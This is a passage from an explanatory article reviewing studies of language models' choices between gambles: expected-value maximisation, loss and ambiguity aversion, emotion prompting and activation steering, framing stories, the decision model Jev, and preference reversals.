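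Andrews also cites Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025), which found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. Finding out whether a model aims to maximize expected value requires looking at which gambles it takes.

### A sure amount or a lottery

Tak and colleagues did not tell the model what to aim for in their lottery questions. Each question offered a choice between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a 30% to 70% chance of a larger prize. They set the prize so that the gamble's EV was between 5% and 15% above or below the sure amount. For example, with a sure $20 and a 40% chance of winning, a prize of $55 gives an EV of $22, which is 10% above the sure amount.

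They fitted the logistic choice rule with an added constant, b:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β × ΔEV + b))

ΔEV is the gamble's EV minus the sure amount, and β again measures decisiveness. The constant b is a lean toward gambling or safety that doesn't depend on the amounts. The model is equally likely to choose either option when ΔEV = −b/β, so b is 0 for a risk-neutral chooser. The models always gave their most probable answer in this study, so the fitted probabilities describe how choices varied with the amounts and wording, not how often a model would answer differently if asked again.

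With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about ΔEV = 0. Non-thinking models often had nearly flat curves, meaning they were hardly more likely to choose a better gamble than a worse one.

This is much stronger evidence of risk neutrality than the three pairs in the Ge study, because the EVs are so close to the sure amounts. Accepting a 30% chance with an EV 5% above the sure amount requires an r above ln(1/0.3) / ln(1.05/0.3), or about 0.96, and refusing one with an EV 5% below requires an r under about 1.04. The Ge pairs only limited r to between 0.73 and 1.24. Qwen3-4B's fitted r was close to 1, as expected from the sharp switch.

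Tak and colleagues also estimated how the model weights probabilities, using a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = e^(−η(−ln p)^α)

If α and η are both 1, the weights equal the probabilities. The fitted curve for Qwen3-4B was nearly straight, so the model showed little sign of overweighting or underweighting the stated probabilities.

Together, these two estimates can't rule out large distortions of utility and probability that cancel out when a gamble has a single prize. For example, a chooser with r = 0.5 who also replaces each probability with its square root takes the gamble when √p × √G exceeds √S, where G is the prize and S the sure amount. Squaring both sides gives p × G > S, which is the EV rule. The distortions would not cancel for an even chance of $10 or $30, which this chooser would value at about $23 although its expected value is $20. The continuity questions used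 gambles of that kind, but included an instruction to maximize money. Linear utility with undistorted weights is still the simplest description of Qwen3-4B's choices, and I know of no reason to expect two distortions that match exactly.

The same model, Qwen3-4B, showed little loss aversion, with a fitted λ of about 1. Tak and colleagues offered it coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss, each between $5 and $14, and let it accept or decline. The Ge study had no bets of this kind. An EV maximizer accepts the 45 of 100 combinations in which the gain is larger, while someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) accepts only 6. For several non-thinking models, the fit implied that a larger loss made a bet more attractive. Tak and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the task rather than a preference for losses.

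These results help explain why conversational and reasoning models choose differently. Qwen3's training is the same in both modes, so training alone can't account for the difference in its choices between them. What the model learned about gambles seems to affect its choices mainly when it writes out its reasoning. This is consistent with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which had the mathematical fine-tuning but had learned to answer without writing out its reasoning. The pattern may be weaker in larger models such as GPT-5.6.

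### When the odds are unknown

Qwen3-4B showed a strong preference between gambles when a question left out the probabilities. Tak and colleagues described two urns of 50 balls, each paying $30 for a red ball. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held an unspecified mix. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

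The EV rule can't settle this choice without a belief about the unknown urn. The known urn is worth 0.5 × $30 = $15. The unknown urn is worth p × $30, where p is the chance of drawing red, but the question doesn't give p. If the chooser thinks every number of red balls from 0 to 50 is equally likely, the average chance of drawing red is 50% and the unknown urn is worth $15 too. A risk-neutral chooser with that belief is indifferent between the urns, and can pick the known one every time without losing any EV.

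The apparent strong ambiguity aversion might therefore be a way of breaking ties. Raising the prize in the unknown urn to $33 would help distinguish the two. A model that still chose the known urn would be giving up $1.50 in EV, or else acting as if the chance of red were below about 45%. Offering the bet on black as well as red would also help, since a model might suspect that the unknown urn contains few red balls. If it preferred the known urn for both colors, that suspicion could not explain both choices.

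Tak and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's choices largely followed the order of the options, although the model had at first appeared neutral about ambiguity.

### Two prices for one mug

The other exception involves no gamble. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which the model would sell an item it had just received, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for the same item. People usually ask more to sell an item than they would pay for it, which is known as the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B did the opposite, asking $5.17 on average to sell and offering $7.89 to buy. All the other models tested also had lower selling prices than buying prices.

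People tend to ask more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it, which mostly causes them to miss trades. The model's reversed pattern could lose it money, because a trader could buy an average item from it for $5.17, sell it back for $7.89 and repeat. EV calculations assume that each outcome has one monetary value, but here the value depends on whether the model is buying or selling.

Tak and colleagues wondered whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. The average selling price was $3.84 when they described the item as one the owner wanted to get rid of, and $4.13 when they described it as a gift that someone else had asked to buy. The difference was in the expected direction, but both prices were well below $7.89. They also suggested that training to be helpful leads models to quote a "fair" price when selling, but they did not test this.

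### Fear in the prompt and fear in the activations

Tak and colleagues tried two ways of making the models emotional. One was to tell the model to pretend to be a person feeling, say, fear or anger, with some example statements. The other left the prompt alone and altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used texts with emotional labels to find a direction v in the activations that separated fearful writing from neutral writing, and then added a fixed amount of it at every word:

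new activation = old activation + c × v / ‖v‖

Dividing by the length of v means that c alone sets the strength of the change. In Qwen3-4B, the change was made in two of the later layers, with c = 35 in the main experiments.

With the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. Milder wording had nearly the same effect. Under the fear prompt, the model also rejected every coin-flip bet, so λ could not be estimated. An anger prompt made it gamble more, even when the gamble's EV was lower than the sure amount.

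This looks more like obedience than a change in attitude to risk, as in the illustrative trace described earlier, where the model overrode its own EV calculation to show fear. In a full trace, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it is morally better to save one life for certain, or to take a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The model correctly calculated an average of 3.5 lives for the second option, but eventually chose the first because its instructions were to act afraid. No degree of risk aversion could justify that choice, since the second option always saves at least three people.

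Altering the activations had milder effects than prompting. Inducing fear this way made Qwen3-4B more cautious, but it still gambled more as the EV rose. In the coin-flip bets, it required an extra gain before accepting any risk of loss. Tak and colleagues consider this more like human fear. Altering the activations was also less reliable than prompting, and with Olmo-3-7B the prompts sometimes separated the emotions more cleanly.

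Some of the caution may come from damage to the model's reasoning. In one trace from Qwen3-8B with c = 100, the model forgets the question, repeats that it is shaking and reasons in circles before choosing $100 today over $105 tomorrow. Such damage could also make the curve less steep, because the model would make errors on both sides of ΔEV = 0. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to fear.

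Both methods slightly lowered the models' scores on the axiom tests, and the drop was larger at higher strengths. Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which even unemotional personas, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made a model's choices substantially less consistent.

The emotion experiments suggest that Qwen3-4B maximizes EV in gambles when nothing in the prompt steers it toward another choice. Even if this default is strong, a single line of instructions can override it.

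### What models do at a tie

The lotteries in the Tak study avoided ties, but *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* includes many ties, about 570 of each model's 2,700 choices. Each gamble was a 50:50 chance with amounts from £0.20 to £12, and the alternative was a sure gain, a sure loss or nothing. The models were instructed to give only the chosen option, without an explanation. The table shows the proportion of gambles each model took when every question was presented on its own.

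| Model | Gamble has higher EV | Gamble has lower EV | Equal EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.140 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.992 | 0.026 | 0.278 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.972 | 0.086 | 0.381 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.969 | 0.056 | 0.264 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.943 | 0.100 | 0.381 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.835 | 0.108 | 0.316 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.829 | 0.536 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.730 | 0.212 | 0.227 |
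| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.108 |

The study left each provider's reasoning settings at their defaults, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

As with Payne's tied problems, declining most ties is compatible with risk neutrality, but a slightly risk-averse chooser would also do it. In the logistic rule, only b matters when ΔEV = 0, and GPT-5-nano's gambling rate of 14% corresponds to a b of about −1.8. The extra EV needed to offset this b depends on β. If β were 30 per pound, for instance, the gamble would need an extra 6p of EV for the model to choose it half the time.

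GPT-5-nano's other choices show that any risk aversion must be slight. It turned down only one in a thousand of the gambles with the higher EV. One of the closest choices in the design is between a 50% chance of £2.50, with an EV of £1.25, and a sure £1.20, and accepting that gamble requires an r above about 0.94. "Risk-neutral with a preference for certainty at ties" and "very slightly risk-averse" both fairly describe this model, and for most practical purposes they mean the same thing.

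The lean toward safety also changed with the setting. When the researchers put 45 choices in a single prompt, GPT-5-nano took 44% of the tied gambles, while its rates for the other gambles barely changed. Plain EV then fitted its choices better than prospect theory, after a penalty for extra parameters. When the gamble was instead buying a stock before a news announcement, the model declined all 184 ties, whether it saw the questions separately or together. A habit of choosing the safer or less active option when expected values are tied fits these results better than a stable dislike of risk, which should not nearly vanish when the questions are presented in a list, but the replies contain no reasons that would confirm such a habit.

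Ties can also make a model look loss-averse. If a model follows EV but always declines bets with an equal gain and loss, its choices will fit any λ slightly above 1. The study therefore does not interpret λ where choices were almost perfectly predictable.

The share of tied gambles a model takes is informative about its attitude to risk only if the model chooses well when the EVs differ. GPT-4o-mini took about half of the tied gambles (57%), but this isn't evidence of risk neutrality, because it also took 54% of the gambles with the lower EV. Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles of every kind, so its share isn't informative either.

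### Reported feelings and actual choices

In the same study, the models rated how they would feel about winning or losing each amount, on a scale from −50 to 50. When they rated one amount at a time, their ratings rose steeply for small sums and then flattened out. Most also rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 on average, but losses of that size at only about −25.

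A model that chose by those ratings would accept an even chance of winning £6 or losing £12. Gemini 3 Flash took 5.6% of the gambles with a lower EV, so it evidently wasn't choosing by them. When GPT-5-nano rated all the amounts together, most of its simulated participants gave the sum of money as their rating of the feeling, with +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it.

Kimi K2.5 is a possible exception. With its earlier ratings and choices in the prompt, it took 74% of the gambles with the higher EV and 26% of those with the lower, compared with 94% and 10% when each question was asked alone. A formula based on its ratings predicted these choices better than a single prospect-theory formula for all 30 simulated participants. But the ratings formula did slightly worse than prospect theory fitted to each participant separately, so the ratings may not have influenced the choices. The longer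 prompt could also have been a distraction. GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed under the same conditions.

### Predicting what people will choose

Models may also apply the EV rule when predicting other people's choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict human choices in 9,831 problems from a large dataset of gambles, where each problem had been answered by at least 15 people. The researchers compared the models' immediate answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning.

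| Model | Correlation with EV, immediate answer | Correlation with EV, step by step | Correlation with human choices, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The human participants' choices had a correlation of 0.48 with EV. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, predicted that people would choose the option with the higher EV in about 97% of the problems. When Liu and colleagues asked it to make the choices itself, the correlation with EV was 0.90, so its own choices differed little from the ones it predicted for people.

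The correlations of 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat exaggerate the difference between GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o gave one answer per problem, while the human data are the shares of people who chose each option, which can't perfectly match an all-or-nothing rule. If those shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the majority always followed EV, the correlation would be only 0.87, though the human correlation of 0.48 is still far below that.

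Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and human choices from 0.48 to 0.61. The model's immediate answers matched both human choices and expected value poorly. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best explanation Liu and colleagues found was that it sometimes used the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

These are older conversational models with no built-in reasoning mode. Still, the jump from 0.28 to 0.94 resembles what happened when Tak and colleagues switched on thinking in Qwen3, though the question here was about other people. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices. Its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had actually chosen.

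## The same odds told as different stories

Payne, whose tied problems appeared earlier, put one set of odds into seven stories and gave them to five models. The amount of risk the models took varied greatly from story to story. They took big risks when a sports team was far behind, but became somewhat more cautious when a career was in trouble. EV can't explain these shifts, because every option in every story had the same EV. Wording may not explain them either, since most of the stories also changed the facts.

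### Three options with the same expected value

Each story offered a safe, a middle and a risky option.

| Option | Payoff | EV | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 points for certain | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middle | 50% chance of 1 point, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Risky | 25% chance of 2 points, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.75 |

(Payne's appendix gives the last variance as 0.375, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.)

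A point stood for something different in each story. In the three civilian stories, the model played a chief executive weighing a merger, a professional considering a career change, or a head coach in the last two minutes of a championship game. In the four geopolitical stories, it led a country through a naval crisis, a border dispute, a fight over a trade route, or the same border dispute told in French. Every story had a gain version and a loss version.

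The models, all now old, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, Claude 4 with and without its thinking mode, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The published totals imply that each model answered each version 25 times, for 250 answers per story.

Payne measured the framing effect as the average riskiness of the choices in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, with the three options scored one point apart. Prospect theory predicts a positive number. The maximum is +2, for a model that always chooses the safest option with gains and the riskiest with losses.

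The three options have the same EV, so a framing effect in this study shows what sways a model when EV doesn't favor any option, not that the model departs from EV. Testing whether a story can outweigh EV would require making the risky option worse, for example by cutting its chance of success from 25% to 20%, which lowers its EV to 0.4. A model that still chose it would be giving up expected value to take the risk.

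### The coach who is 15 points behind

The championship story produced by far the largest effect. When the team trailed by 15 points (the loss version), the models chose the all-out attack 85.6% of the time. When the game was tied (the gain version), they chose the safe option, controlling the tempo, 88.8% of the time.

These two figures imply an average framing effect of about 1.5 to 1.7, depending on how the remaining answers split between the other options. GPT-4o had an effect of +1.84, so its 25 pairs of answers moved a total of 46 steps out of a possible 50. Even the smallest effect, Gemini's, was +1.4.

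This looks like a dramatic confirmation of prospect theory, but a tied game and a 15-point deficit are different situations, and a coach who only wants to win should treat them differently. Suppose that any lead wins the tied game and that a game still tied at the end is a coin flip. The chance of winning is then:

- 100% with the safe option, which guarantees a lead of half a point
- 75% with the middle option
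- 62.5% with the risky option

The safe option is clearly best, although all three have the same EV in points.

The coach of the team that is 15 points behind has good reason to take risks, because losing by 17 is no worse than losing by 15 if only the title matters. As stated, none of the options can help, since even the best outcome only stops the opponent from adding two points to its lead. But an "all-out aggressive offensive" suggests some chance of scoring that the stated numbers don't include. A model that relied on that description and on ordinary knowledge of sport would choose it.

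GPT-4o's published answer follows this reasoning. It rejects the safe option because that option would probably not change the result, and describes the attack as the only realistic chance of a comeback. It also mistakenly treats preventing two points as something that might turn the game around.

The models' choices therefore fit prospect theory, but they also fit the choices of a coach who maximizes the probability of winning and has no aversion to losses, so we can't use this story to tell the two explanations apart.

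### Careers, mergers and crises

The career story had the opposite effect. All the models took more risk in the gain version, where emerging fields offer growth, than in the loss version, where the person's industry is shrinking and laying people off. The effect was −0.37 for GPT-4o and −0.52 for Gemini. Again, the facts differ between the versions. Someone facing a layoff has more reason than someone with secure prospects to choose a guaranteed job in a stable field over a startup that may fail.

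The merger story had little effect. Both o3 and Claude 4 without thinking scored +0.08, equivalent to two of 25 answers moving by one step. GPT-4o scored −0.20 (five steps) and Claude 4 with thinking scored −0.24 (six steps). With so few answers, differences of this size could easily be noise.

Most of the geopolitical results went in the direction prospect theory predicts, with effects of up to +0.64 for Claude. The exceptions were GPT-4o and Gemini in the trade story and Gemini in the French one. But the models hardly ever chose to escalate, the riskiest option. They did so only once in more than 700 decisions in the three English stories, so nearly all the shifts in their choices were between negotiating and a matching response.

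Payne attributes this restraint to the language of diplomacy, arguing that it prompts the models to act as responsible leaders. A simpler explanation is that the options have the same EV only in points of territory. An overwhelming military operation also risks deaths, sanctions and a wider war, which the score leaves out. A model that gives these risks any weight should reject escalation when it offers no more territory on average than a negotiated settlement. The published answers from o3 mention casualties and damage to alliances as reasons against escalating.

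In the French version, the models escalated in 6.4% of the loss decisions and 3.3% of the gain decisions, or about 12 times in all. Payne takes this as evidence that the French language, or the culture in French training data, makes escalation seem more acceptable. The translation may be partly responsible. It labels the option *escalader*, which in ordinary French usually means to climb something, so the label is less alarming than the English "escalate."

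### Which stories change only the wording?

A proper framing test keeps the outcomes fixed. The most famous example is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Both groups had the same two options, but 72% of the first group chose the certain one, compared with 22% of the second.

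None of Payne's seven stories meets this standard. The championship story fails because the score is different, the career story because the person's industry is different, and the merger story because the company's market position is different.

The geopolitical stories come closer. Both versions of the naval crisis start with the same paragraph, in which State B has occupied islands that State A claims, and their options have the same odds. But in the loss version, the waters belong to State A and may be lost for good, while the gain version presents the occupation as a justification for extending State A's control. Many people would accept more risk to defend their own territory than to exploit a rival's provocation, for moral and legal reasons that have nothing to do with a reference point. One of o3's answers to a loss version recommends a military response partly because it would count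 as self-defense.

The positive effects in these stories are therefore better evidence of framing than the championship result is, but they still mix framing with different stakes.

The method used earlier to reframe the $3.50 question would also give a cleaner version of the points problem. The chooser would start with 2 points and then pick one of these:

- lose 1.5 points for certain
- a 50% chance of losing 1 point and a 50% chance of losing 2
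- a 25% chance of losing nothing and a 75% chance of losing 2

The final totals are exactly those of the gain version.

### Calculating EV did not remove the effect

The models wrote a rationale before giving their decision. Payne had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, read the rationales and record whether each rationale included a calculation of the options' EVs.

| Story | Calculates EV, coded by Claude Sonnet 4 | Calculates EV, coded by GPT-4o |
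|---|---|---|
| Career | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Merger | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Championship | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Naval crisis | 32.4% | 34.8% |
| Border dispute (French) | 27.6% | 32.8% |
| Border dispute (English) | 25.6% | 28.0% |
| Trade route | 20.4% | 23.2% |

Payne describes the coders as almost completely in agreement, and their rates differ by between 0.4 and 5.2 percentage points. Similar rates can hide disagreement about individual texts, and the coders, both language models, might both tend to miss a calculation or report one that isn't there. Still, the gap between the career story and the geopolitical ones is far too large to be explained by coding errors of a few points.

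The models also differed widely from each other. In the geopolitical stories, o3 calculated EV about 85% of the time, while the averages in the table imply that the other four models did so in only about 12% to 16% of cases. GPT-4o rarely calculated EV in any story. Claude 4 with thinking often did in the merger and career stories, but much less often in the geopolitical ones. Gemini and Claude 4 without thinking calculated it little in the geopolitical stories and somewhat more in the civilian ones.

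Payne suggests that calculation is associated with a smaller framing effect overall, but it did not significantly predict the size of the effect. The association is also inconsistent across stories. Models calculated least often in the trade story, where the framing effect was among the weakest, and about half the time in the championship story, where it was very large.

This makes sense, because working out the EVs shows only that the options tie. In two of o3's published answers, for example, the model correctly finds that all three options are worth 0.5 points. In one, a loss version, it then chooses the matching military response, on the grounds that a settlement would reward the incursion and the response would preserve deterrence. In the other, it negotiates, on the grounds that the risk of failure matters most and a settlement avoids it.

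The options had equal expected value, so a risk-neutral chooser could pick either one, and the answers show o3 using the story to break the tie. Payne's conclusion that the story overrode o3's mathematical understanding is therefore too strong.

The same point explains an apparent conflict between Payne's results and those on bare lotteries. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to framing, while Payne found no systematic difference between models that reason at length and models that don't. In the bare lotteries one option had the higher EV, so calculating correctly gave a model an answer in both versions, but it didn't settle the choice in Payne's stories.

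The rationales are also an incomplete record of how the models decided. Both o3 and Claude 4 with thinking reason before they write the visible answer, so they may have made calculations that the rationales leave out. The rates measure how often the models presented a calculation as relevant, and the models may have treated arithmetic as less appropriate in a speech about sovereignty than in a business decision.

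### Removing the story

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation. The problem stated a starting position, which was below the reference point in the loss version and at it in the gain version. Payne defined the value of an outcome as the change from the starting position and asked for the action with the highest expected value. In one set of trials the models could declare indifference, and in the other they had to pick one option.

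| Model | Declared indifference when allowed | Chose the certain option when forced |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 200 of 200 | 199 of 199 valid answers |
| GPT-4o | 196 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

Both models calculated the EVs correctly, and the starting position made no difference to the forced choices. (The two sets add up to 800 trials. One of Payne's tables gives the number of symbolic trials as 400, but the study's stated total of 2,550 decisions requires all 800, on top of the 1,750 from the stories.)

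Payne sees the contrast with the stories as proof that language creates the framing effects, with the models reasoning perfectly in symbols and adopting human biases when the problem is in words. But the symbolic version removed the story and also told the models what to maximize. It defined value as the change in points, which makes the starting position irrelevant and indifference the only correct answer. The test shows that the models could recognize this and do the arithmetic, but it shows little about how they would treat losses if the objective were left open.

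Two further conditions would separate the explanations. The first would keep the championship story but tell the coach to maximize expected points. If the models then became indifferent, the lack of a stated objective would explain much of the original effect. The second would keep the symbols but leave out the definition of value, so the model would have to determine whether a loss counts for more than a gain.

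In the forced choices, both models chose the certain option every time, although no instruction favored certainty. Payne interprets this as an aversion to variance, but it could equally be a stronger form of the tie-breaking habit that seemed to explain GPT-5-nano's choices.

The order of the options could also explain the result. The certain option came first in the list, so a model that worked out that all three were optimal and then named the first would give the same answer. At least one answer from o3 explicitly gives the absence of risk as its reason, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but shuffling the options would have settled the question.

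Whatever its source, the tendency doesn't hold in every story. The championship options also tied, and the certain one was again listed first, but most of the answers for the trailing team were the riskiest option, which was listed last.

### A model that returns probabilities instead of text

A more recent study examines framing with Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 for making quick decisions inside other software. A program sends Jev a description of a situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. It doesn't write text. In the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the founder, Almeida (2026), calls it a "System One" model, after Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

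Jev's relation to language models is unclear. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the company describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture or training data. Jev's results may therefore not hold for the other models in this comparison. Jev also gives no rationale, so there is no way to see whether it computes an EV.

Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) note in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* that when a model generates its answer as text, the probability behind the answer is usually unavailable or unreliable. Jev returns this probability with each decision, so researchers can see a frame's effect on the model even when the chosen answer stays the same.

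Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev on a classic framing problem and on their own edited version of it. Each version offered a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one with the same EV. They collected 500 responses for each frame of each version, with the certain option listed first in half of them. The human figures they cite for comparison, 72% and 22%, come from the disease problem.

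Jev's choices barely changed between the gain and loss frames. In the original problem, it chose the certain option in all 500 responses to the gain frame and 485 of 500 to the loss frame. The 15 exceptions all came when the risky option was listed first. In the edited problem, it chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses.

In the original problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points, as prospect theory predicts. But in the edited problem, it lowered that probability by an average of 11 points.

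The study also reports Jev's confidence, which for two options is twice the probability of the chosen option, minus 1. Reversing that formula gives the approximate probability of the risky option in each case.

| Version | Frame | Average confidence | Approximate probability of the risky option | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gain | about 90% | 5% | 0 of 500 |
| Original | Loss | 16–25% | 38–42% | 15 of 500 |
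| Edited | Gain | 32–43% | 29–34% | 0 of 500 |
| Edited | Loss | 57–60% | 20–22% | 0 of 500 |

The choices look stable because Jev always returns the most probable option, so it picks the certain option whether it gives the risky one a probability of 5% or 40%. If Jev instead picked at random according to its probabilities, it would gamble about 5% of the time in the original gain frame and 40% in the loss frame, and its choices alone would show a large framing effect. A chatbot that answers at temperature 1 chooses roughly this way, so counts of its choices are not directly comparable with Jev's.

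The difference can matter in practice. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of customer-service software that acts on a decision if its probability is at least 80% and otherwise refers the case to a person. At that threshold, software using Jev on the original problem would choose the certain option in the gain frame (about 95%) but refer the case to a person in the loss frame (about 60%).

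It is less clear what the probabilities mean. TypeSafe trains Jev so that its probabilities match how often its answers are right, but when two options have the same EV, neither is right. A 40% probability could then represent a moderately strong preference for certainty, an estimate of what people would choose, or something else. Whatever the probabilities mean, an irrelevant change in the description altered the output substantially.

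Jev's steady preference for certainty is compatible with risk neutrality, because a risk-neutral chooser can pick either option in a tie. Another problem in the study gives some indication of whether Jev still prefers certainty when it leads to a worse result. Jev had to choose between a program that would completely eliminate one risk and an equally expensive program that would reduce total harm by more. It usually chose the larger reduction (413 of 500 responses, or 82.6%), but the order of the answers had a large effect. Jev chose the larger reduction in 99.6% of responses when it came second and only 65.6% when it came first.

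### Does the model remember the problem?

A model might answer the disease problem from memory, as it might the classic lottery questions. Comparing answers to the original and edited problems is one way to look for this, though the evidence is mixed.

If Jev had learned the typical human answers, it should have favored the certain option for gains and the risky one for losses. Its answers for gains fit this very well, since it gave the certain option about 95% in the original problem, compared with around 70% in the edited one. It also shifted toward risk for losses, but not as far as people, 78% of whom gambled.

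If Jev had instead learned the lesson that equivalent descriptions deserve the same answer, its probabilities should have stayed about the same in both frames, but they moved by 34 points. A mixture of the two lessons could produce these numbers. Since a mixture can fit almost any result, though, that fit only weakly supports recall.

Another test in the same study gives stronger reason for concern about familiar problems. Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often get this wrong. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers.

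Imperatrice and colleagues then tested Jev on 30 new scenarios, which varied in subject, wording, grammar and language. Of its 15,000 responses, 54% were wrong. Jev was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine, so its perfect score on the famous problem was a poor guide to how it would do on others. They note that this does not establish that Jev memorized the original. Some of the new scenarios may have been harder, and the eleven perfect scores show that Jev can follow the rule in problems it has not seen in that form.

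Familiarity also made no difference on short trick questions, such as the one about a runner who overtakes the person in second place. Jev answered all six well-known questions and all three adapted ones correctly every time. If it had relied only on memorized answers, it should have gotten some of the adapted questions wrong.

Payne offers a different argument against recall. If the models had memorized the rule that people gamble when facing losses, they should have applied it in every story, but in the career story they took more risk with gains than with losses. This rules out the simplest kind of recall, but the models could still have learned a separate piece of conventional wisdom for each situation, such as that a losing team should attack and that someone whose industry is collapsing should find a steady job. Payne gives a similar explanation, that models absorb patterns of language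 which carry assumptions about the world.

The career result suggests that the reversed framing effect in Jev's edited problem may have come from the story's subject rather than its unfamiliarity. Imperatrice and colleagues tested only one edited version, and they ran it separately from the original. They repeated each prompt hundreds of times, which gave precise estimates for those prompts but no information about others. A set of 30 framing problems, like their conjunction scenarios, would be more informative, especially if some kept the disease and changed the numbers while others kept the numbers and changed the subject. If recall is responsible, the 34-point shift toward risk should shrink as the wording gets further from the original, whatever the subject.

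## Choosing between gambles and pricing them

In most of the experiments so far, the models picked from a list of options. Asking them to price the same gambles is another test of EV reasoning, because a chooser who ranks gambles by EV would rank them the same way in both tasks. People often rank them differently, and an experiment from May 2026 found the same inconsistency in four recent language models.

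### Why a choice and a price should agree

An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 each have an expected value of $8, so a risk-neutral chooser would be indifferent between them and would sell either for $8. If the $40 prize rose to $45, the second gamble would be worth $9, and the same chooser would prefer it and ask $9 for it.

Risk aversion doesn't break this link. The lowest price at which someone should sell a gamble is its certainty equivalent, and anyone who prefers one gamble to another also has a higher certainty equivalent for it. With the utility function x^r, the two original gambles compare as follows:

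| r | Price of the 80% chance of $10 | Price of the 20% chance of $40 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.40 | $1.60 | 80% chance |
| 0.8 | $7.57 | $5.35 | 80% chance |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | $8.00 | $8.00 | either |
| 1.5 | $8.62 | $13.68 | 20% chance |

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble but prices the other higher, such as choosing the likelier bet but putting a higher price on the one with the larger prize. No value of r produces this pattern. It conflicts with every theory that gives each gamble a single fixed value, including prospect theory if the reference point doesn't change. Prospect theory can account for the reversal if the reference point shifts, which may happen when a question about selling treats the chooser as the gamble's owner.

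### Students and casino players

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tried to produce such reversals by pairing a bet that was more likely to win with one that had a larger prize and a similar EV. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (EV $3.95), and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (EV $3.94).

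In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named a minimum selling price for each bet separately. They chose the bet more likely to win 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Whenever they had chosen the likelier bet, 127 of the students later asked more for the other one. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings were just as high when they made these reversals, so indifference doesn't explain them.

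The prices were further from EV than the choices would suggest. On average, students asked 7 cents less than EV for the likelier bets and $3.56 more than EV for the high-prize bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

Their second experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, the ratio of the two prizes correlated 0.55 with how many people bid more for the high-prize bet, but practically not at all (−0.03) with how many chose the bet more likely to win. Differences in the possible loss strongly affected choices but not bids. Reversals were also less common in this experiment, which asked for buying prices. These are generally lower than selling prices, which leaves less room for overpricing.

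The third experiment used real payoffs. After each of 14 students named a selling price, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to generate a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise, the student played the bet. Asking too much could only mean turning down an offer worth more than the bet, so the best strategy was to state its true value, but the students still reversed their preferences.

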